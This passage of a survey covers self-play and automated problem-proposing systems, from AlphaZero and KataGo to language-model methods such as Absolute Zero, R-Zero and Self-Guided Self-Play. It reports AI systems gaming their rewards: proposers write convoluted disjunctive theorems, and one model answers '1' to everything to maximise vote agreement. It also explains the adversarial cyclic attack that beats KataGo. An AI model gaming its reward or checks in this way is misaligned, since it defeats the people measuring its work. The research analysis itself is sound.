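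The researchers found other loopholes. Some scorers checked only at selected points that a function was positive, so it could still be negative between them. Others relied on unreliable answers from cheap language models.

A score can also be correct and still guide the search badly. In the touching-spheres problem, the goal is to fit as many spheres as possible, and an arrangement with one slight overlap fails just as completely as one with many large overlaps. Georgiev and colleagues instead fixed the number of spheres and scored each arrangement by its total overlap, which AlphaEvolve could reduce gradually. Once the total was almost zero, they used a separate mathematical argument to prove that an arrangement with no overlap existed.

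*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve on three further problems. It leaves mathematicians to design scores that reflect the mathematics they intend and to prove any general theorem that the constructions suggest.

### From constructions to proofs

Romera-Paredes and colleagues placed theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because a proof either works or fails, so the search has no partial score to improve. AlphaProof Nexus, a newer Google DeepMind system, combines evolutionary search with the proof assistant Lean. Perlavisión's *De Google DeepMind, llega una IA para las matemáticas* describes several agents that explore proofs in parallel and score one another's approaches, while Lean checks the logic.

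In *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), the system edits marked regions of Lean files, much as AlphaEvolve edits marked code. Some regions hold the proof, and others hold values within the theorem, including whether a conjecture is true or false, so the system can decide to look for a disproof. The rest of the statement stays as people wrote it.

AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, according to Perlavisión. Critics have objected that people had to supervise the translation into Lean, and that several solutions were already in the literature or answered reworded versions of the problems. Lean's kernel would not detect either of those last two faults.

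### Self-play in Go and chess

In program search, the programs improve while the scoring function stays fixed, whereas game-playing systems also improve a scoring function. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go from the rules alone, while its predecessor, AlphaGo, began with records of human games. AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

Both use a neural network that takes a position and produces two outputs. The first, $p$, gives each legal move a probability of being worth playing. The second, $v$, forecasts the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

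Before each move, the program runs a tree search of several hundred simulations or more. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of play, choosing at every step the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + k\,p(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average forecast for the positions that earlier simulations reached through move $a$, $N(a)$ is the number of times they chose that move, $N$ is the sum of these counts over all moves, and $k$ is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network rates highly and that the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program includes this forecast in the averages for the moves that led there.

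The search can change the network's initial ranking of moves. Suppose $p$ gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The search finds that the opponent has a strong reply a few moves after the first, so that move's average falls and the search visits the second more often. At the end, 20% of the visits have gone to the first move, 70% to the second and 10% to the third. These shares form a new set of probabilities, $\pi$, which is usually better than $p$ because it takes the replies into account. The program chooses its move from $\pi$.

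When the game ends, the rules give the result $z$, which is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Training then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the following loss for positions from the game:

$$(z - v)^2 - \pi^{\mathsf T}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term compares the forecast with the result. If the network gave a position 0.6 and the player won, the term is 0.4² = 0.16; if the player lost, it is 1.6² = 2.56. The second term is smallest when $p$ matches $\pi$. In the example it is about 1.18, and it would fall to about 0.80 if the network learned to produce the search's probabilities directly. The last term discourages large parameters, with $c$ setting its weight. The next games use the improved $p$ and $v$, which make the search stronger, and the stronger search produces better targets for $p$.

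The system learned its own standard for judging positions, the forecast $v$, as TD-Gammon learned its scoring function. The search applies this standard thousands of times in a game, and the game's result then tests it. A single result is weak evidence, because a player can lose from a good position through a later blunder, but such accidents tend to average out over millions of games. The targets in $\pi$ are not an independent test of $v$, because the search calculated them mostly from the network's own forecasts. Apart from games that the search follows to their end, the only check from outside the network is $z$, which is determined by rules that self-play cannot change.

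The learned standard became very good. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero played a 100-game match against Stockfish, the leading chess program, winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it must have chosen or judged them far better. *Learning to Play* (2026) stresses that a single design was both general and strong, whereas earlier programs had relied on methods specific to each game.

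### The attacks on KataGo

These results measure AlphaZero against strong players who were trying to play well. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) instead trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a leading open-source Go program that also learns by self-play. KataGo did not learn from the games. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

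*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) calls the attacker's strategy very weak and reports that it loses to human amateurs. KataGo would easily beat those amateurs but loses to the attacker, so the three form a circle in which each beats the next. The Elo system, which *Learning to Play* uses to compare AlphaZero with other programs, gives each player a single number and predicts results from the differences. No set of such numbers could describe this circle, and KataGo's high rating against ordinary opponents did not reveal its weakness.

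The main method is the cyclic attack. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. A competent human player would see the danger, but KataGo often responds too late to save the ring, and losing it decides the game. The method is simple enough that human experts have learned it and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

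More search does not easily solve the problem, because KataGo uses its network to choose which moves to explore and to evaluate the resulting positions. If the network does not detect a threat to the ring, most simulations will explore other moves. The attack also works against other strong programs, including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt, although the original attacker trained only against KataGo and wins less often against other programs.

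One defence is to add the attack to the training games, but Wang and colleagues found that the underlying weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained this way. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tested three defences: training on hand-constructed positions resembling the attack, repeatedly training new attackers and defenders against each other, and using a different type of neural network. Some protected against known attacks, but none withstood attackers newly trained to beat them. Most of the effective new attacks were variations on the same cyclic method.

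KataGo's network is convolutional, meaning that it builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, which might explain why it misjudges a large ring. To test this, the researchers trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker beat it in only 2.5% of games, but an attacker trained against it succeeded with a cyclic attack, which a human expert could also carry out. This result helps narrow down the cause, which the researchers suspect is either AlphaZero-style training or deep learning in general.

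The rules of Go correctly gave the win to KataGo's opponent each time the attack succeeded. KataGo was vulnerable because self-play had supplied too few results from positions of this kind. A program playing against itself meets only the positions that its own style of play leads to, and if neither side tries to capture a large ring, no result can show that $v$ misjudges one. Even a perfect outer standard can correct a learned judgement only where the system's games test it, and in this case testing it took an outside opponent.

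## Models that write their own problems and let a program check the answers

A model learning by reinforcement needs problems that it solves only some of the time, and it runs out of them as it improves. People can write more, but hard problems with reliable answers take a long time to prepare. Several groups have therefore extended self-play to language models by giving the model two roles, as robotics researchers had already tried with simulated agents. The model writes problems as the proposer and tries to answer them as the solver. A program checks the answers, so the solver's reward is grounded, meaning that it comes from something other than the model's own judgment.

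### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model in both roles on short Python programs. For most problems, the model first writes a program and an input for it, and Python then runs the program to get the true output. For example, if the program adds up the even numbers in a list and the input is [3, 4, 8], Python returns 12.

The researchers use such programs for three types of task. In a deduction task, the solver is given the program and the input and must predict the output, 12. In an abduction task, it is given the program and the output and must find an input that fits. Python runs the program on the solver's input and compares only the outputs, so [12] would be as good an answer as [3, 4, 8]. In an induction task, the solver is given several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and must write the program. Python also runs that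 program on pairs the solver was not given, so a program that only lists the examples will fail.

In each round of training, the model sees a few of its earlier problems and is asked to write something different. Python runs what it writes, and a filter keeps a problem out of the training data if its program crashes, returns nothing, uses a forbidden software package or gives different outputs on two runs. The model then attempts the remaining problems, and Python marks the answers. A single update adjusts the model for both roles, writing problems and solving them, by comparing each reward with the average for the same role and task type.

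The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a badly formatted one. For the proposer, the researchers estimate the solver's success rate $\bar r$ on the new problem from several attempts and pay

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the solver succeeds once in eight attempts, the proposer earns a reward of 0.875. Four successes earn it 0.5, and eight earn it nothing. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest problem that the solver still manages to solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as a reward for moderate difficulty. Lucky guesses also count as successes. If a program scrambles its input into a number from 0 to 7, a solver that guesses will be right about once in eight tries, and the proposer could earn 0.875 for a problem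 that teaches the solver nothing.

The trained models improved on public tests of coding and mathematics, none of which the researchers had used in training. The table gives the average of the scores in the two subjects.

| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
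| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |

Larger Qwen models improved more, and they improved most in mathematics even though they were trained only on problems about programs. The largest model's score rose from 20.2 to 43.0 in mathematics and from 60.0 to 63.6 in coding.

It is less clear whether self-written problems are better than human ones, because the result depends on which version of Qwen the models started from. Among models that started from the coding version, self-play was about six points ahead. From the general version, self-play reached 46.8, while the best comparable model that other researchers had trained on problems chosen by people reached 48.6. The 7-billion-parameter self-play coding model finished 1.8 points above that model, but it started from the coding version.

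Zhao and colleagues say their method uses zero data, meaning no problems or answers from outside. People still supplied a model pre-trained on a vast amount of human writing, the Python interpreter, the three task types, the prompts and the formula for the proposer's reward. Their experiments suggest that the choice of task types mattered more than what the proposer learned. The general 7-billion-parameter model averaged 46.8 when trained in both roles on all three task types. Its average was 45.4 when it was trained only as a solver, and 43.3 when it kept both roles but used only deduction tasks.

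### Programs with proofs

A solver's program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried. Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, avoided this problem by using Verus, a tool that checks programs written in Rust against a formal specification. The specification states which inputs the program must accept and what must be true of its output. The solver writes the program along with hints for a proof, and Verus accepts the program only if it can prove that the program meets the specification for every permitted input. Verus sometimes rejects a correct program because it cannot complete the proof, so the researchers trained the solver on accepted programs and did not penalise it for rejected ones.

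The proposer writes the specification that determines whether a program passes or fails. Verus can check that the specification is well formed, but not whether anyone would want a program that meets it. For example, if a specification for a sorting program required only that the output be in order, a program that always returned an empty list would pass.

The researchers began with 274 problems translated from another verification language. Without training the proposer, they showed it twelve existing problems, each labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to the solver's recent success rate, and asked for a new one at a given level. After training, the solver, a Qwen coding model with 3 billion parameters, solved 65.6% of the original problems on a single attempt. A copy trained the same way but without new problems solved 34.5%. On a separate set of programming problems, the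 figures were 25.3% and 11.0%.

Wilf and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. When they trained the solver on all its programs, whether or not Verus had accepted them, success on the original problems fell from 65.6% to 31.8%. Removing the difficulty labels lowered it only to 60.2%. One reason may be that the labels gave the proposer little control over difficulty. The solver's average success rate was 55% on problems the proposer meant to be easy and 36% on those it meant to be hard.

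In *ANCORA*, Yang (2026) used the same model and checker but also trained the proposer. The proposer gets a reward of 1 only if exactly one of eight attempts at its problem passes. A new problem joins the pool only if it differs enough from existing ones, passes some rough checks for empty requirements, and has at least one solution that Verus accepts. Success on the translated problems rose to 81.5%, or 74.3% with the prompt format that Wilf and colleagues had used. On a third set of problems, both methods solved about 19%. Yang's figures come from a single training run, and the model needed a lot of preparation before the main training, rising from 0.4% to 26.6% by imitating examples, first from larger models and then from its own verified output.

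Yang also trained each role alone. When only the solver learned, progress levelled off early. When only the proposer learned, the problems it invented became either trivial or unsolvable, and success fell below its starting level within 400 steps. Even in the main run, the proposer's output became much less varied over time.

### Invented theorems

A proof assistant can confirm that a theorem is true, but most true statements are uninteresting. MINIMO, an early system described in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024), ran into this difficulty. It started as an untrained network, with no human text and only the axioms of propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory. The rules of the formal language restricted its output to well-formed statements, so it could produce conjectures even before training, though many were false.

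MINIMO searches for a proof of each conjecture and measures difficulty by how unlikely the network was to choose the steps of the proof. It labels the hardest tenth of proved statements "hard" and learns to write statements that match a given label, so the researchers can ask for hard ones. At first it proved only 10 to 20% of its conjectures, which left little to learn from, so the researchers also used the failed searches. A failed attempt to prove that 2 + 1 = 0 may still prove that 2 + 1 = 3, and MINIMO keeps that statement and its proof as an example. Without this technique, its conjectures soon became easy again.

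After five rounds, the average proof of a group theory conjecture had grown from 2.67 steps to 5. MINIMO had also become better at proving theorems from a logic textbook and a teaching game, although it had not trained on them. But its harder conjectures were mostly just longer. The one with the longest proof, at nine steps, reads

$$\text{if } e = (g^{-1})^2, \text{ then } e^2 = e(e(e((g^{-1})^2))).$$

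Here $e$ is the identity, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged, so both sides equal $e$. Poesia and colleagues trace the problem to MINIMO's fixed library. MINIMO cannot name a result and build on it, as mathematicians do, so it can make a statement harder only by making it longer. They suggest that future systems might need some measure of how useful or interesting a statement is.

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, analyse how far such a system could get. They treat theorems as points in a network and connect two theorems if every prover under consideration has nearly the same chance of proving either. The proposer moves from theorems that the prover can handle to their neighbours, and the prover trains on what it finds. The result depends on how well connected the network is. In the simplest case, there must be a constant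 $\kappa$ such that every finite set of theorems $A$ satisfies

$$\kappa\,|\partial A| \ge \deg(A),$$

where $\deg(A)$ counts the connections of each theorem in $A$ and adds them up, and $|\partial A|$ is the number of connections that lead out of the set. This means that a fixed share of the connections always leads to new theorems, however many the prover already knows. Chen and Li prove that, given some further assumptions about how well the prover learns, the number of theorems it can prove then grows exponentially with the number of rounds. If each round added 10%, for example, 100 theorems would become about 260 after ten rounds and 1.4 million after a hundred. If the theorems formed a single long chain, only the ends of the known section would lead anywhere new, and growth would be far slower.

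A prover could achieve exponential growth by learning ever longer sums. Chen and Li therefore propose a second measure, which counts the theorems within $\tau$ steps of one that the prover can already prove. If two provers each know six theorems, but one prover's are all in the same cluster and the other's are spread over two, the second will have more within reach. A proposer that aims for this kind of variety would waste less effort on near-copies. But the measure counts every theorem within reach equally, so a region of dull theorems would score as well as an equally large region of important ones. It is also unknown whether real mathematics meets the connectivity condition.

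### Scoring the worth of a problem

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) collected 3,323 mathematics problems that people had written and software had translated into Lean, and set out to solve as many as possible. This fixed goal made the worth of invented problems easier to test, because an invented problem is useful if practising on it helps the solver with one of the target problems.

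Self-Guided Self-Play uses three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to write Lean proofs. In each round, the proposer writes a simpler, related theorem for each target that the solver has not yet proved. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each invented theorem, and Lean checks the proofs. The solver then trains on its correct proofs of problems that it solves at most half the time.

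The third copy, called the Guide, scores each invented theorem using a rubric, a written list of grading criteria. It rates the theorem's relevance to the target from 0 to 5 and the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and adds a mark of 1 if the theorem contains unnecessary assumptions. If complexity is 3 or 4, the theorem scores nothing. Otherwise its score is

$$R_{\text{guide}} = \max\big(0,\ \text{relevance} + (2-\text{complexity}) + (1-\text{redundancy})\big).$$

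A theorem with relevance 4, complexity 1 and no unnecessary assumptions therefore scores 6. The researchers multiply this score by a difficulty reward, which is 1 minus the solver's success rate. The difficulty reward is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the round. If the solver proved this theorem in two of eight attempts, and it was not among the easiest 30%, the proposer would earn 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 before rescaling.

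Bailey and colleagues ran this for about 200 rounds. To compare methods, they fitted a curve to the share of targets solved at least once:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$C$ is the number of texts the models have generated, $R_0$ is the share solved at the start, and $A$ is the share the curve approaches in the long run. $C_{\text{mid}}$ and $B$ set where and how steeply the curve rises. The estimated $A$ for self-play was 7% higher than for ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone. The ordinary method never solved 1,346 of the targets, and self-play solved nearly a tenth of these.

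After 6.3 million generations, the 7-billion-parameter model had also solved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved with four attempts at each, or about 13,300 attempts in all. The comparison favours the smaller model, which trained on these same problems throughout the run and received credit for any target it solved along the way. Bailey and colleagues present the larger model's score as a reference point.

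Without the Guide's score in the reward, the proposer eventually learned to write convoluted theorems. Over 80% of its conclusions had the form "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets, and their average length grew to nearly ten times that of the targets. A plausible explanation is that proving any one part proves the whole statement. The proposer could therefore combine one provable part with several that the solver can't prove, so that the solver succeeds only when it happens to try the right part. Such a theorem scores well under the difficulty formula. Lean correctly accepted the proofs, and the solver had more solvable problems to train on than before, but it solved fewer targets.

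However, the loss was modest, with an estimated limit of 65.5% without the Guide and 67.1% with it. Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, but this one was 1.6 points, and the version with the Guide was also ahead at every stage of the actual run. Showing the proposer an unsolved target seems to have mattered more. A proposer with neither a target nor a Guide still wrote many difficult problems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. An untrained proposer that saw the targets helped only until the solver had mastered the kinds of problem the proposer wrote.

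Bailey and colleagues decided what makes a problem worthwhile and wrote that standard into the Guide's prompt. They did so after a long trial run in which they repeatedly read the invented problems, identified what was wrong with them and told the Guide to mark down problems with those faults. This is why the rubric is so specific about conclusions with several alternatives. The Guide applied the standard, and the researchers tested whether it was useful by comparing how many targets were solved with and without the Guide. The Guide did not change during training, so if the proposer had found another way to write useless problems that scored well, a person would have had to notice and revise the rubric. The researchers suggest training future Guides on which invented problems are followed by a solution to the target.

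### Longer tasks

Writing a good problem is harder when the task involves many actions. A proposer that asks an agent to move money between accounts or rearrange a kitchen may ask for something the accounts or the kitchen don't allow. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) has the proposer explore the environment first and then carry out the task it will set. The system saves the state of the environment each time the proposer marks a subtask as complete, and again at the end. The proposer then describes the task in words. The solver starts from the same initial state and is given only this description, and a program compares the states the solver reaches with the saved ones.

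A solver that reaches the right final state receives a reward of 1. Otherwise its reward is the share of subtasks it completed, such as 0.75 for three out of four. Partial rewards help because solvers often fail to finish long tasks. If a solver has a 1% chance of success and the system compares eight attempts at a time, all eight fail 92% of the time. The solver would learn nothing from those attempts if only the final state were rewarded.

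The proposer's reward is highest for tasks that the solver completes half the time, the same rule the algebra student chose for her exercises. The reward is also higher for tasks with more subtasks and a wider variety of actions. The table compares the difficulty part of this reward with the other formulas, where $p$ is the solver's success rate.

| Source | Difficulty reward | 1 success in 8 | 4 in 8 | 8 in 8 |
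|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | $1-p$, or 0 if $p$ is 0 or 1 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bailey and colleagues | the same, but 0 for the easiest 30% | 0.875 | 0.5 or 0 | 0 |
| Yang | 1 for exactly one success | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Liu and colleagues | $1-\lvert 2p-1\rvert$ | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

The last formula gives the highest value to problems that the solver gets right half the time, while Yang's gives them none. The experiments used different models and tasks, so their results do not show which formula is best. Yang tried two alternatives within his own method, including one that peaks at a success rate of one half. He reports that training was equally stable, although the results depended on the choice of formula in some configurations.

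A saved state can also be the wrong standard. Suppose the proposer buys the second-cheapest blue shirt but describes the task as buying the cheapest. A solver that follows the description correctly will end in a different state and fail. The system's filter would not catch this mistake, because it checks only that every app or object in the description appears in the record of what the proposer did.

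Such mismatches cannot have been common enough to ruin the training. On AppWorld, a test in which agents complete tasks across several apps, a 30-billion-parameter agent trained only on tasks it wrote itself completed 59.67% of the test tasks. An agent trained the same way on human-written tasks completed 62.65%, but people had spent five months preparing AppWorld's data. Liu and colleagues got better results from human-written tasks when the agent had trained on its own tasks first.

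## Models that grade themselves by agreement or confidence

Python can work out what a program prints, and Lean can confirm a proof, but no program can answer every word problem. If a model invented the problem, there is no answer key either. Some researchers therefore ask the model the same question several times, treat the most common answer as correct, and reward the samples that gave it. Others reward the model for being confident.

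### R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one language model, one as proposer and one as solver, and train each in turn on mathematics problems while the other stays fixed. The solver answers each new problem ten times. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that match the most common one, the proposer earns

$$1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty for resembling other problems in the same batch. Before the penalty, the reward is 1 when five of the ten answers agree and 0 when all ten do.

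This is Explorer-Zero's formula in a different form. In Explorer-Zero, success meant reaching a state that a program had saved, whereas $\hat p$ measures only agreement. The proposer can earn as much for a problem on which the solver gives the same wrong answer five times in ten as for one that it gets right five times in ten.

The proposer then writes 8,000 problems, and R-Zero keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers match the most common one. The solver trains on these, with a reward of 1 for matching the most common answer and 0 otherwise. Huang, Yu and colleagues hope that the filter also removes badly written problems, because ambiguous questions tend to produce scattered answers. But the filter keeps a problem if seven of the ten answers share the same mistake.

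After three rounds of R-Zero training, the average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to 49.9. With an untrained proposer, it reached only 45.0. An 8-billion-parameter model rose from 48.6 to 53.7. R-Zero did not use the tests' answer keys in training, so the models improved by an external standard. The smaller model also improved on tests of general reasoning, from 26.3 to 31.2, but reached only 26.7 without the filter.

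### Other rewards from the model's own output

*Test-time* methods apply the same reward to questions that people wrote, without using the answers. *TTRL* (2025) trains a model on the questions it will be tested on, and reports that the trained model can beat the majority vote that supplied its rewards. This is possible because the votes change during training, so a model that learns a better method on some questions may then give a correct majority answer on others.

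Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, give the proposer only a topic, such as algebra word problems. They considered having the proposer supply answers too, but saw no reason to trust it over the solver, since both come from the same model. Instead, the solver earns a reward of 1 for matching the majority of its sampled answers, and the proposer earns 1 unless those answers all agree or all differ. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations. However, training with a reward for correct formatting alone raised the scores to 82.6% and 55.3%, so most of the gain in algebra may have come from learning to format answers.

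Intuitor, the method in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), dispenses with voting and rewards confidence. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, write its reward as

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $y_{<t}$ is the part written before token $t$, and $U$ is a distribution that makes every token equally likely. The reward is 0 if the model gives every possible next token the same probability, and it grows as the model concentrates its probability on a few of them, whether or not the answer is right.

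Open-ended tasks, such as giving advice, have no short final answer on which samples could agree. In *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the proposer writes a question $q$ together with a hint $h$. The answering model first writes an answer $a$ of $T$ tokens without seeing the hint, and the proposer's main reward is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\Big]$$

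$\delta$ is large when the hint makes the model much less likely to write its first answer. If the hint halves the probability of every token, $\delta$ is log 2, about 0.69. The model then answers again with the hint, and G-Zero trains it to prefer the hinted answer. G-Zero uses only the half of the answer pairs with the lower $\delta$, because very different answers can make training unstable.

Huang, Liu and colleagues report gains of 3.74 points on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and 5.21 points on a 2025 mathematics competition. But $\delta$ measures how much a hint changes the answer, and a misleading hint can change it as much as a helpful one. To prove that the method works, they assume that the hinted answers are usually better after filtering, but nothing in the training loop checks this.

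### When most samples are wrong

Suppose a model answers a question 16 times, giving the same wrong answer 12 times and the right one four times. One form of agreement reward equals the share of the 16 answers that match, so each wrong answer gets 12/16 = 0.75 and each right answer gets 4/16 = 0.25. A grounded reward would give each wrong answer 0 and each right answer 1.

Under Group Relative Policy Optimisation, the average agreement reward is 0.625, so the wrong answers score 0.125 above average and the right ones 0.375 below. Training makes the wrong answer more common, so it is likely to win the next vote by a larger margin. Once all 16 samples agree, they all earn 1, and comparing them with the average no longer changes the model. With the grounded reward, the average is 0.25 and the right answers are 0.75 above it.

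Agreement can still help a model that is usually wrong, provided its mistakes vary. If the 12 wrong samples had all been different, each would have scored 1/16, or about 0.06, while each of the four right ones would still have scored 0.25. Voting reduces random errors, but it cannot reduce an error that most samples share. Taking more samples then doesn't help, just as buying a second copy of a newspaper, in Wittgenstein's example, doesn't check the first.

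Shared errors can be common. The system in *Tempo-Zero* (2026) writes multiple-choice questions about videos and computes the answers with a program, so the researchers could check majority votes against those answers. Across 7,420 groups of eight samples, the majority answer was wrong 52.5% of the time. In 14.8% of the groups, all eight samples agreed on a wrong option, so a filter that keeps unanimous answers would have kept it. According to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), wrong majorities become much more common on harder questions, where a model most needs to improve.

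The most extreme case in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) is a 1.7-billion-parameter model that was trained on majority votes and learned to answer "1" to almost every question. Giving the same answer regardless of the question made its votes agree perfectly, so its average reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00. Its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of questions whose correct answer was 1. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar collapse on hard competition problems, where the majority answer was almost always wrong from the start.

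### A gate on the problems

Most proposed remedies change the reward. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, argue that it matters more which problems enter the training data. They had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model write short Python programs and predict their outputs, much as Absolute Zero does, and varied three parts of the method:

- The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate. In the grounded version, success means matching Python's output. In the ungrounded version, it means matching the output that the proposer claims its program has.
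- The solver earns either a grounded reward of 1 or 0, or the agreement reward from the example above.
- The gate, when on, runs each program twice and admits it only if it finishes with the same output both times. With the gate off, any response in a readable format enters the training data.

The researchers ran seven of the eight combinations and repeated them in a small artificial language with 15 operations on whole numbers, in which every valid expression evaluates to exactly one whole number. The table gives the solver's accuracy after training. Before training, it was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the small language.

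| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Ungrounded | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Ungrounded | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Ungrounded | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

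In Python, all the runs with the gate succeeded, and all those without it fell below 0.01. Even the gated run in which neither role had a grounded reward reached 0.67.

Pu and colleagues found two causes for the failures. With the agreement reward, the samples came to agree on wrong answers, and within about 200 steps the solver was earning nearly the full reward with almost no correct answers. With the grounded reward, the training data filled up with programs whose output varies from run to run or depends on how Python displays a decimal. A correct prediction of one run may not match another, so the solver learned little from the reward.

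The small language rules out such programs, so the researchers can tell the two causes apart. Without the gate, the solvers with a grounded reward stayed close to their starting accuracy, while those with an agreement reward fell well below it. The gains with the gate on are less certain than the losses because the test had only 150 problems. A score of 0.60 is three correct answers above the 0.58 that the researchers count as no change.

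Pu and colleagues also report that, without the gate, an agreement-trained solver in Python reached the false consensus in fewer steps when the proposer's reward was grounded. They attribute this to the grounded proposer writing clean, well-structured problems, on which samples can most easily agree. The Python result rests on one pair of runs, and in the small language the solver with the grounded proposer finished higher, at 0.38 against 0.18.

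To see how strict the gate must be, the researchers let through a fixed share of the programs that should have failed, using the run with no grounded rewards. Letting through 5% of them from the start barely affected test accuracy, which was 0.668 instead of 0.674, but the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training problems grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at 20% but only 0.004 at 40%. The collapse wasn't visible on a broader test that included other kinds of task, where the score at 40% was still slightly above its starting level.

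A 5% leak did much more harm when it began after 150 steps of training with a strict gate than when it was present from the start. Accuracy at step 500 was 0.481 with the late leak, compared with 0.686 with a strict gate throughout. The researchers do not explain why the late leak was so much worse. With only one such run, it is hard to say how much damage a small leak usually does.

The strict gate also limited how much the system could learn. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the training data, and learning stopped once the solver had exhausted the stored problems.

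The gate is an outside check because Python runs every program and people set the rule for validity. A program must finish and give the same output twice to count as a valid problem. The run that reached 0.67 without grounded rewards therefore still depended on the gate to remove unanswerable problems. It shows that agreement can be a good enough reward when something else ensures that the problems are sound, but not that a model can do without outside checks. R-Zero has no equivalent gate for its word problems, because its filter uses the same votes that produce the answers.

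### Decline over rounds

Huang, Yu and colleagues found that R-Zero's gains did not last. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after one round, and one with 4 billion peaked after three. *R-Diverse* (2026) reported that the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 49.1 to 42.9 by the fifth round, close to the score Huang, Yu and colleagues measured before training.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds. Accuracy peaked at round 4, then levelled off, and began to decline at round 9. Common warning signs, such as the variety of the text and the spread of the rewards, did not reveal the decline. The researchers instead trained a small language model on each round's problems and answers and measured how well it predicted the next round's:

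$$C_t = \bar\ell(\mathcal D_t) - \bar\ell(\mathcal D_{t-1})$$

Here $\bar\ell$ is the average difficulty of predicting a token for the small model trained on round $t-1$, and $\mathcal D_t$ is the text from round $t$. If the new text is no harder to predict than the old, it probably contains little that is new. $C_t$ reached zero at round 3, one round before the peak and six before the decline. Wang, Li and colleagues propose stopping when $C_t$ stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds.

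The rule needs no answer key, but $C_t$ measures novelty, not correctness, so a round of new mistakes would also raise it. The researchers needed the answers to a separate set of problems to tell that the rule worked. A developer who uses test scores to stop R-Zero at its best round is also relying on an external standard.

He, Zuo and colleagues found the same rise and fall with other rewards based on agreement or confidence. In their experiments, the timing of the collapse depended more on the starting model than on the details of the method. Models trained on small, specialised sets of problems did not collapse.

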